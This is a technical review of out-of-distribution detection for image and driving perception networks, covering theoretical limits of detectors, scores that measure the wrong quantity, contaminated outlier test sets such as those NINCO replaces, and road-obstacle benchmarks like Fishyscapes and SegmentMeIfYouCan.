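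Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for any score, there are outlier distributions on which the detector does no better than random guessing at any threshold. This holds even if the score is computed with perfect knowledge of P.

An example with four inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose P produces a, b, c and d equally often. The detector gives a and b a score of 0.2, and c and d a score of 0.6. Let Q produce only a and c, each half of the time. Under both P and Q, half of the inputs score 0.2 and half score 0.6. Whatever value of κ the developer chooses, the detector rejects the same share of inputs from Q as from P, so the AUROC is 0.5.

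The general proof also keeps the distribution of scores and changes which inputs produce each score. It requires only that different inputs often share a score, which is hard to avoid when a single number summarises thousands of pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also give a continuous example. P is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points centred on (0, 0), and the score is based on P's probability density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. If every point moves onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre, the scores stay the same. Anyone who saw a hundred of the moved points would notice the line, but a detector that scores one input at a time cannot detect it. A monitor that pools many frames could, and the theorem does not cover such monitors.

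In both examples, P could also have produced every outlier. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is true of outliers in practice. Someone drawing pictures from a distribution of animals and vehicles would not expect to find a house number, however many they drew. It is therefore reasonable to assume that P and the distribution of outliers do not overlap, although Zhang and colleagues call this assumption "untestable". If it holds, a detector that used the exact density of P would be perfect, because that density would be zero at every outlier.

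But real detectors have to estimate P, and a very small error in the estimate can make them fail completely. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal inputs and 10,000 outliers, and the estimated model wrongly gives the outliers 1% of the total probability, spread evenly. Each outlier then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each normal input has 0.99/1,000,000, which is slightly less. The model rates every outlier as more normal than every normal input, so the AUROC is 0.

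Tests on normal data would hardly reveal the error. The usual measure of how well such a model fits, the average log-probability of fresh normal inputs, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 outliers instead of 10,000, a similar error would change it by 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such errors may be why generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, even though the models never seem to generate house numbers.

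### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

In practice, a developer has samples of normal data but no complete description of P. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when such samples are enough. The details here follow the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which also covers the AUROC.

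They use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when training data lead to reliable predictions. A learning algorithm receives n labelled normal examples and no outliers, then picks a classifier h from a fixed class, such as all networks of a given design. The classifier must label normal inputs correctly and reject outliers. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error possible within the class as n grows, at a guaranteed rate that is the same for every pair of normal and outlier distributions in a stated collection.

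Write R_in(h) for the classifier's error on normal inputs, R_out(h) for its error on outliers, and α for the share of outliers among all inputs. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if, for every α from 0 up to 1,

min [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

where each minimum is over the classifiers in the class (strictly, it is the greatest lower bound). In words, one classifier has to be about as good on normal inputs as the best specialist for normal inputs, and about as good on outliers as the best specialist for outliers.

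Learning to detect outliers can be impossible when the normal and outlier distributions overlap. Suppose a frame with light haze could come from either distribution. A classifier that accepts everything is correct when the frame is normal, and one that rejects everything is correct when it is an outlier, but no classifier can both accept and reject the same frame. So no algorithm can learn detection for every possible pair of distributions, except in trivial cases where the classifiers all reject the same inputs.

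Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for a class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension if some classifier in the class can accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. In normal supervised learning this helps, because enough training data will produce a good classifier.

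For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that ruling out overlap is sufficient exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Intuitively, a detector could then accept the inputs in its training data and reject all others, and with enough data, the training set would include nearly all normal inputs. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a 784-pixel grey image with 256 possible shades per pixel has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, so no developer can rely on having collected most of the normal ones.

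Fang and colleagues also give a condition closer to practice, for developers with a limited number of normal datasets. For each normal distribution, a single classifier must be nearly optimal both on the normal data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. Whether this holds depends on which outlier distributions the developer has to consider. It can hold when the outliers clearly differ from the normal images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

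### What weaker demands recover

The PAC definition requires the developer to know in advance how much data will be enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls this uniform learnability and compares it with a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. Under the weaker requirement, the algorithm collects normal examples and determines as it runs when to stop, but it must eventually stop with a good detector.

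No algorithm can always meet even the weaker requirement if the developer assumes only that normal inputs and outliers do not overlap. However many samples the algorithm collects, an unseen input could be a rare normal one or an outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for any algorithm, there is a case in which its expected error is at least about α(1 − α). If half of all inputs are outliers, this bound is 25%, while guessing gives an error of 50%. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some classifier in the class made no errors.

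With further assumptions, detection becomes learnable again:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable without a data limit known in advance? | Learnable with a known limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of at least τ between normal inputs and outliers | yes | yes, if the normal inputs also lie within a region of known width |
| The density of the normal inputs, or of the outliers, changes gradually | yes | yes, on the same condition |
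| The normal inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| A convex region, with the normal inputs spread continuously over it | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

The simplest detector based on the gap accepts an input if it lies within a distance τ of some training example and rejects it otherwise. By assumption, no outlier is that close to a normal input, so the detector rejects every outlier. It may raise many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as the training examples fill the normal region.

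Gradual density works for a similar reason. If the density of the outliers is zero at every normal input and can rise only slowly with distance, few outliers can lie very close to a normal input. The detector can then accept inputs within small balls around the training examples and miss few outliers. If the density of the normal inputs changes gradually instead, the algorithm estimates that density and accepts the regions where it is clearly above zero.

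If the region is convex, the detector accepts every point between training examples. Assuming a continuous spread rules out the case where nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle. In that case, joining finitely many training examples with straight lines would cover the inside of the circle but almost none of its edge, so the detector would reject nearly all normal inputs.

These results explain why detection can work, but a vehicle developer could not apply them directly. The developer has to know τ beforehand, and nobody can measure the distance to the nearest outlier without having the outliers. The amount of data required is another obstacle. Dividing each pixel's range in half splits the space of 784-pixel images into 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Real images occupy a tiny part of this space, so a detector needs far fewer examples than that, but the theorems do not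 give a number for street scenes.

### Scores that measure something else

The theorems apply even to ideal scores. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common scores have a more basic fault, which is that they don't measure what a developer wants to know, whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance in feature space measures whether the network represents the input unusually, and softmax confidence measures whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to choose.

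An experiment with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks shows the fault in feature distances. The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but its training had not required it to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and it represented the two almost identically. A standard feature distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

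Larger networks learn more features, but the features needed to detect an outlier depend on the outlier. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept only the directions in feature space that best exposed a given outlier set. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but they had to use the outliers to find those directions, and directions chosen for one outlier set made the detector worse on others. The developer therefore faces the same circularity when choosing features within the network.

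Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error no feature distance could remove. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both the normal images and the outliers, an advantage that no real detector has. On a difficult outlier set, it still fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate more of the images.

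Confidence scores were low on some normal images and high on some outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network rightly has low confidence in any single label, even though the image is normal. Confidence scores separated such photographs from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was as confident on pictures of striped textures, which were outliers, as on normal images. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, confidence scores missed more than 60% of outliers on average.

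Whether this makes the question wrong depends on the detector's purpose. Cheng and colleagues require the detector to reject inputs on which the network is uncertain. A crowded photograph may well be one, so rejecting it can be correct under that requirement. The dogs and the striped textures are failures under either requirement, because the network is confident and none of its labels is correct.

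Li and colleagues tested several proposed remedies. One adds a class for "anything else", which the network learns from known outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large outlier set. This improved detection on most outlier sets with new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits, and it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on normal objects whose appearance had changed. In a car, the better detection would not justify this loss if it meant recognising fewer pedestrians in light rain.

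Developers also cannot rely on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from training a network on too little data, to detect outliers. This uncertainty shrinks as the network is trained on more normal data, whether or not outliers exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of the normal data. Normal data can help a developer estimate only the denominator. The numerator describes the outliers, so the developer has to assume something about them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the examples in an "anything else" class must represent the outliers that will occur, and that this is often unrealistic in autonomous driving,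 where each outlier is different.

### Which assumptions about outliers justify an inference

The impossibility results allow the worst possible outliers, but natural outliers are not selected to defeat a particular detector. A horse walks onto the road for reasons unrelated to the detector's blind spots. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties and the outliers are average cases rather than worst cases. This is a fair point, but a developer who relies on it in a safety case has to state the helpful property and give evidence that outliers in operation have it.

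One option is to specify the outlier distribution, Q. If the developer can describe both P and Q, the best possible detector, according to statistical theory, compares the input's probability under each. Zhang and colleagues point out that this detector is best only for the specified Q. A good result on simulated fog therefore supports a claim about fog that resembles the simulation.

Another approach is to assume that the test outliers come from the same source as those in operation. Ordinary statistics can then bound the miss rate, provided the developer samples the outliers from operation rather than assembling them by hand. OD-test needs a looser assumption, that the next outlier will differ from the known ones about as much as one standard dataset differs from another.

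The gap assumption supports the strongest conclusion, because a detector built on it misses nothing if the assumption holds. It suits a failed sensor that sends a blank image, but not weather. Fog, for example, thickens gradually, so no gap separates the last frame inside the operating domain from the first one outside it. Some errors near that boundary are unavoidable, but they may do little harm if the network copes with slightly thicker fog than the domain allows.

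The horse is a harder case. It is plainly different from a pedestrian or a parked car, but that difference in meaning does not guarantee a gap in the numbers that the detector compares. A distant horse changes only a few pixels, and the network may represent even a nearby one much as it represents a familiar object, as Li and colleagues' network did with dogs and cats. The developer can photograph horses and measure the gap, but can only assume there is one for animals or objects that nobody has thought to photograph.

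## Test sets that contained the wrong images

A team that photographs horses to test its detector also has to check that the photographs are a fair test. They are not if half of them also show a pedestrian, if an engineer already used the same horses to fit the detector, or if every horse picture came from a different camera than the normal frames. A held-out shift set, a test set of unfamiliar inputs kept from the developers or from tuning, therefore has to meet three requirements:

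- The outliers show nothing that belongs to the classes the network learned.
- The outlier classes are absent from the data used to train the network and fit the detector.
- No artefact of preparation, such as resizing, separates the outliers from the normal images.

Researchers have found tests that failed to meet each requirement. Some of these errors made detectors look much better than they were, and others made them look worse than random guessing.

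### Artefacts of resizing

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced one of the most popular groups of outlier sets. The normal images were CIFAR photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. To get outliers of the same size, the researchers shrank photographs from three other collections, TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN.

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) showed that spotting these outliers did not require a neural network. A simple statistical model of pixel colours, which ignored shapes and objects, reached an average precision above 99% on all three shrunken sets. (Average precision is the share of true outliers among the flagged images, averaged over thresholds.) When the outliers were instead a class held out from CIFAR-10, the same model scored 11%, about what guessing would achieve if one test image in ten were an outlier.

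*CSI* (2020) attributed the problem to faulty image processing that left artificial noise in the shrunken pictures, and rebuilt two of the sets with a corrected routine. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) attributed it to the common nearest-neighbour method of resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest.

Even ordinary resizing can reveal where an image came from. For *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers shrank photographs from large web collections, enlarged them to their original size and kept only the differences from the originals. Networks trained on these differences identified the source collection correctly 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the photographs. If a car developer took outliers from the web and normal frames from the car's own camera, a detector could score well just by telling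 the two sources apart. SMIRK's developers avoided this problem by rendering the shapes and the people in one simulator.

### Known classes in the outlier sets

Larger tests usually use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as the normal data. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of the outlier sets that researchers pair with ImageNet. They counted an image as an outlier only if it contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background.

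| Outlier set | Images showing a known class | Example of an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | hayfields, although "hay" is a known class |
| Species | 57.0% | fungi, although "mushroom" is a known class |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4% | rainbow lorikeets and "lorikeet" (in the benchmark as a whole) |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% | as above |
| COOD | 38.2% | orange trees and "orange" |
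| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | bobwhite quails and "quail" |
| 360 OpenSet | 26.9% | organ pipes and "organ" |
| Textures | 25.6% | stripes on a zebra |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | pickles and "cucumber" |

Only two sets were nearly clean: OpenImage-O, with 4.9%, and a set of plants from the iNaturalist website, with 2.5%.

A careful reader of the class lists could have found the hayfields, an overlap that Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination. Incidental contamination, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife, does not show up in the labels, so someone has to look at the pictures to find it.

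Researchers built a replacement test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and species records, and left it out if any reasonable reading of an ImageNet class covered it. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one ImageNet class is also called simply "orangutan", even though its Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image by eye, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image in which an object from one of those classes was even partly visible, and any image they were unsure about. They considered automatic filtering impossible for a hard test because it would require the kind of detector that the test is meant to challenge.

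The 64 classes were not chosen at random, because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might turn up in use.

### What contamination does to a score

The usual convention in this field is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal images, then record the share of the outlier set that it also accepts. Suppose a share p of the outlier set really shows known classes. If the detector accepts a share m of the true outliers and a share a of the known-class images among them, then

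recorded miss rate = (1 − p)m + pa

A perfect detector accepts no true outliers, so m = 0. It accepts known-class images at the same rate as other normal images, so a = 0.95. On Species, where p is 0.57, its recorded miss rate would be 54%. Its AUROC would be about 1 − p/2, or 0.715, because a known-class image from the outlier set scores higher than a normal image only half the time.

A worse detector can get a better result. Many known objects in these sets are small or half hidden, and a weak network may not recognise them. The detector then rejects the image, and the test counts this as a success. The two imperfect detectors in this table are invented:

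| Detector | True outliers accepted (m) | Known-class images accepted (a) | Recorded miss rate on Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 95% | 54% |
| Strong | 20% | 95% | 63% |
| Weak | 40% | 60% | 51% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues show a real test image of a desert road, empty except for a pole. The image was supposed to contain no known class, but "pole" is one. A modern vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, and this counted as a miss. An older network, ResNet-50, was not confident in any class, so it got credit for rejecting the image.

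The measured effect on whole detectors was milder than in the invented table. The researchers compared softmax confidence on a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, a feature distance that allows for how the features normally vary. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the recorded miss rate by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning therefore widened the Mahalanobis distance's existing lead and did not reverse the order of the two detectors.

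NINCO's separate classes also show where an apparently good detector fails. The transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had the best average, yet it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. The researchers also added simple artificial images that a camera fault could produce, such as all-black, all-white and all-grey frames. With another modern network, ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every one of these blank frames, although they should be the easiest outliers to detect. Detectors therefore need a separate test for blank images from a failed sensor.

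### Unknown objects among the normal images

The normal images can be wrong too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) checked 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators examined each image separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed a known class, and 980 were too unclear to label.

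A good detector should reject the 655 images, which make up 1.3% of the validation set, but a test that relies on the original labels counts each rejection as a false alarm. If the threshold allows the detector to reject 5% of normal images, correctly rejecting these 655 would use up about a quarter of that allowance.

Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 images into an outlier set. A recent image classifier, paired with the best of 21 detection methods for each set, missed 16.9% of NINCO but 65.0% of the new images. Sampling error on 655 images is under four percentage points, too small to explain the difference. Much of the difference arises because the new set contains only images that human labellers had already mistaken for members of a known class. The 65% miss rate therefore applies to close lookalikes and would be too high for something like a horse on a road.

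### An unknown class that the network had learned

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a different fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off random parts of a document classifier, records how the classifier's internal values change, and compares these changes with those for normal documents. Its AUROC on memos, the supposedly unknown class, was 0.326, far worse than guessing.

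The classifier had been trained on memos, and the data used to define normal responses for the detector also included them. The detector scored memos as more typical than new documents from the official normal classes. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector, and the AUROC rose to 0.911. Keeping the original classifier and testing on advertisements instead, which were not in its training data, gave 0.936.

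A low score alone does not prove a leak, as GradNorm's failure on photographs showed. Balachandran therefore proposes a diagnostic that combines two measurements:

1. The tester feeds the normal images and the outliers through the network and saves its internal representation of each.
2. The tester trains a simple linear classifier, with the correct labels, to separate the two groups, and measures its AUROC on images kept back from this training.
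3. The tester fits two standard detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples, on normal data only, and takes the better AUROC.
4. If the linear classifier scores at least 0.95 and the better detector scores below 0.65, the tester suspects a leak.

The reasoning is that a network trained to recognise memos represents them differently from other documents, so a classifier trained with labels can pick them out almost perfectly, while a detector without labels scores them as familiar. A new class that is hard to detect is usually also harder to separate with labels. In a test on newsgroup posts, for example, the network had not been trained on posts about Mac hardware, and the linear classifier scored only 0.882 at separating them.

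Balachandran planted leaks in 20 settings with image classifiers, and the diagnostic flagged 18 of them. It also flagged one of 32 settings without a leak. In the 20 leaked settings, the better detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78. Removing the class from the detector's fitting data, without retraining the network, raised it to between 0.81 and 1.00. This improvement is stronger evidence than the fixed thresholds, which came from the single memo case. The 52 settings are not independent, because they reuse the same four networks. Even the original memo leak was borderline on the document classifier's ordinary internal representation, where the diagnostic flagged it in only two of five runs.

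Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs, matching each of the four networks with six outlier sets, and found no leaks. The diagnostic flagged one pair, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. This was a false alarm because CIFAR-10 had not been in the fitting data, although its broad classes overlap with the finer ones in CIFAR-100.

The diagnostic passed STL-10 as an outlier set for CIFAR-10, though the two share nine of their ten classes. Balachandran considers this result correct because no STL-10 images were in the fitting data. But most STL-10 images are not outliers by the standard of Bitterwolf and colleagues. The diagnostic can detect a class that leaked into the fitting data, but someone still has to check what the images show.

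### Known and unknown objects in one image

Labeling a whole image as in- or out-of-distribution works badly for an object detector such as YOLO, because one image can contain both known and unknown objects. The usual benchmark tests a network trained on everyday objects (Pascal-VOC) or driving scenes (BDD-100K) on outlier images that supposedly contain no known objects. Any box the network draws there and the OOD detector accepts counts as a miss.

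*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) found known objects in 104 of 1,852 outlier images. These images made up 5.6% of the set but contained 220 known objects, equal to about 13% of everything the networks detected in the set. Networks draw boxes mainly around things that look familiar, so a small share of contaminated images can have a large effect on the results. The contamination raised the recorded miss rate by 9.85 percentage points for the everyday-object network and 5.58 points for the driving network.

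The normal images had the opposite problem. An automatic count found an unknown object in an estimated 16.5% of the driving images and 8.7% of the everyday ones. If the network labels a camel as a horse and the OOD detector rejects the box, the test counts the rejection as a false alarm. To stay within the 5% limit, the tester has to loosen the threshold, and the detector then misses more real outliers.

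Wu and colleagues also tried removing unusual examples of known classes, such as oddly shaped birds, from the normal images. This lowered the miss rate of a nearest-neighbour detector from 54% to 45%. They advise reporting both figures, but a safety case should rely on the 54% figure, because unusual members of a known class, such as SMIRK's construction worker, are part of normal operation.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the benchmark also leaves an image out of the calculation if the network draws no box in it, which happened with up to 59% of the images in one outlier set. A car's network could therefore miss a horse completely without affecting the AUROC. The researchers cleaned the benchmark, first automatically and then by hand, and compared the detections with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. The methods found about 14%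 of the objects that resembled known classes and 3% to 9% of the least similar ones. The AUROC did not differ clearly between these groups.

### Outliers that a foundation model has already seen

Some newer detectors use CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of web data to match images with captions. The developer lists the known classes by name, and the detector flags an image that matches none of them well. CLIP has almost certainly seen horses, so a horse is not outside its training distribution, even if the developer's list omits horses. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, therefore defines outliers for such detectors by the task's list of classes, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining.

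Researchers disagree about whether this exposure is a problem. *VL4AD* (Zhong et al., 2024) presents it as a strength because the model can recognise many objects without further training. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls it information leakage because the model may identify a test outlier from memory instead of inferring that it is unfamiliar. Recognising a horse from memory is useful in a car, but a good test result on horses is then evidence about how the model handles objects that are common on the web. It is weak evidence about how the model would handle broken farm machinery that hardly anyone has photographed.

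Two studies found little effect from overlap between pretraining data and test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet helped more with the NINCO classes that version also contained, and saw no substantial difference. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) measured how far various datasets were from 15 million images used to pretrain CLIP, and found no clear correlation between distance and detection performance. Neither result rules out an advantage from overlap on particular objects.

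However, the scores of some CLIP-based detectors depend heavily on whether they are given the outliers' names. These detectors compare each image with a second list of "negative" labels, for things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried different lists on their 655 images with eight models. With 5,000 dictionary words, the models missed 75% of the outliers on average. With the names of lookalikes that a language model suggested for each known class, they missed 59%. With the outliers' true names, they missed 14%, and the best model missed 6%. A developer who knows the test labels could therefore get a high score without changing the model.

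A tester can at least make the developer finalise the model and both lists before anyone chooses the outliers. The tester can then report results separately for outliers whose names were on the negative list. If the test uses photographs taken after the model's training data were collected, the model cannot have seen those exact images, though it may have seen the same kinds of object. *Recent Advances* suggests specialised test material such as pathology slides or satellite images, which is less likely to overlap with web data. That may suit a general comparison of methods, but a car developer would learn more from rarely photographed objects placed on a real road.

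### A checking procedure

These findings lead to checks that a test team can carry out before it trusts a score:

1. Before collecting images, write down the known classes and a rule for doubtful cases. Label the limits of the operating domain separately.
2. Have two people outside the development team inspect every outlier image and every normal image used to set the threshold. They should label each object, without seeing the detector's scores, and a third person should help settle disagreements. Report results with and without the doubtful images, since these may be the ones closest to the boundary. If the set is too large to inspect in full, a random sample of 400 images with no known objects shows, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.75% of the set is contaminated.
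3. Search the training data, the detector's fitting data and any list of negative labels for each outlier class. If a class might have leaked, remove it from the fitting data and refit. A large jump in AUROC points to a leak, and the team should then retrain the network without that class or choose another one.
4. Record outliers and normal images with the same camera and process them with the same software. Then try to separate them by pixel colour and smoothness alone. If that works, find out whether the difference belongs to the hazard, as the greyness of fog does, or to the way someone prepared the files.
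5. Test blank and corrupted frames separately, with a pass mark for each kind, so that a good average cannot hide a total failure.
6. At the threshold the vehicle will use, report the miss rate for each outlier class, together with the number of images behind it. For an object detector, also report how many unknown objects received no box, because the OOD detector never had a chance to reject them.

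## Road-obstacle test sets with real and pasted objects

When the outliers are objects on a road, recording them with the same camera as the normal images takes a lot of work, because someone has to put each object in front of a car, drive towards it and label the pictures. Some researchers have done this, while others have pasted cut-out objects into ordinary street scenes or collected photographs of unusual objects from the web.

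These test sets are for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The network has usually been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities with 19 classes used for scoring. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that confidently labelled a tiger as a person. The detector computes an outlier score for each pixel and would ideally mark the whole tiger and nothing else.

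### Staging, pasting and collecting

*Lost and Found* (2016) presents the oldest of these sets. Its developers wanted to detect lost cargo and other small hazards with a stereo camera. They chose 37 kinds of object that they considered representative of road hazards, filmed them in 13 street settings and labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, reports 42 kinds of object and gives the Stuttgart area as the recording location. The developers excluded objects lower than 5 cm from their results. They counted children and bicycles as hazards, although a network trained on Cityscapes is trained to recognise both.

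Of the 35 kinds of object in the test half, 26 also appear in the training half. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), another survey, argues that testers should treat these 26 as background. That makes sense for a detector trained on Lost and Found, but all 35 kinds may be new to one trained only on Cityscapes.

Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Static by pasting objects from 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and boats, into Cityscapes pictures at random sizes and positions. Software then adjusted the pasted objects to match the background. For Fishyscapes Web, a script searches the internet by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and a person removes unsuitable ones. The researchers also relabelled part of Lost and Found and dropped the children and bicycles. Lost and Found used the same camera setup as Cityscapes,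 so the relabelled part allows a comparison between pasted and real objects.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two test sets. The anomaly track has web photographs, each of a different scene, with animals, unusual vehicles and other objects that fit none of the 19 classes. The obstacle track returns to staged scenes. The researchers took 222 pictures themselves and added 105 from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020). The pictures show objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland, some at night or in snow. At least three people reviewed the labels of every picture in both tracks.

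| Set | Test pictures | Kinds of object | What counts as unknown | Score of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,068 (later papers use 1,203) | 35 | any hazard on the road, even a child | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | a selection of the above | objects outside the Cityscapes classes | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12 classes | the pasted object | 2.5% |
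| Fishyscapes Web | changes with each edition | whatever the keywords find | the pasted object | 2.6% to 2.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 26 | objects outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the picture | 14% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 31 | anything on the road that is not drivable surface | 0.3% |

The rule for the obstacle track avoids arguments about whether a rickshaw is a kind of car. But it also lets a detector do well just by recognising road surface, even if it cannot tell known objects from unknown ones.

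The scores in the last column are average precision, calculated over pixels. Random guessing gives a score equal to the share of unknown pixels in the set, so a score of 30% is poor on some sets and impressive on others. Researchers also report a false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels.

### Safeguards against tuning to the test

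Blum and colleagues explain that a test set with public normal pictures and outliers is a problem because a good score may come from a detector that separates normal pictures from everything else, or from a classifier trained on those particular outliers. Readers can't tell which from the score, and the OD-test experiments showed how badly such a classifier can do on new outliers.

SegmentMeIfYouCan publishes its pictures but keeps nearly all the labels private. Participants run their detectors on their own machines and submit the results for scoring. They can still choose settings by looking at the pictures. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may design methods that overfit the benchmark even without the labels.

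Fishyscapes was stricter and kept the test pictures hidden too. It released only 30 labelled pictures from Static and 100 from Lost and Found. Participants submitted executable code, which the organisers ran. Fishyscapes also added artificial fog to some Static pictures so that a program could not find the pasted object by comparing the picture with the Cityscapes original.

Because the organisers had the code, they could rerun every earlier submission, and they planned to do so every three months on newly collected web objects. A detector submitted in March, for example, would be tested on objects collected in June. This comes closest to testing unforeseen objects, though people still choose the keywords.

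Some of these safeguards may no longer be in use. Lost and Found has none, because its developers published the set, and Chan and colleagues used its test labels to score detectors themselves. SegmentMeIfYouCan appears to be active, since *SAFe* (2026), from September of that year, still uses both tracks. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) combines the SegmentMeIfYouCan pictures with those of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and labels each unknown object separately. Its submission page, CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024), had three entries and no closing date in December 2024.

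Fishyscapes shows fewer signs of activity. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports results on the validation images, whose labels are public, so detectors can be tuned to them. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses Static and Lost and Found but not the web objects. It is unclear whether anyone still renews the web objects or runs submitted code.

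### The same detectors on pasted and real objects

Blum and colleagues ran 11 variants of six detection methods on all their sets. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of six of these variants.

| Detector | Real objects (Lost and Found) | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet network, trained to spread its class probabilities on unlabelled regions | 34.3 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 |
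| Extra class for unlabelled regions | 10.3 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Disagreement among repeated runs | 9.8 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Feature density, a model of how common each internal representation is | 4.3 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 3.5 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The feature-density detector ranked first of the 11 on Static and on the March web objects, but fifth on real objects. The Dirichlet network ranked seventh on Static and first on real objects. At the threshold where it caught 95% of the unknown pixels in the real pictures, it still flagged 47% of the ordinary ones.

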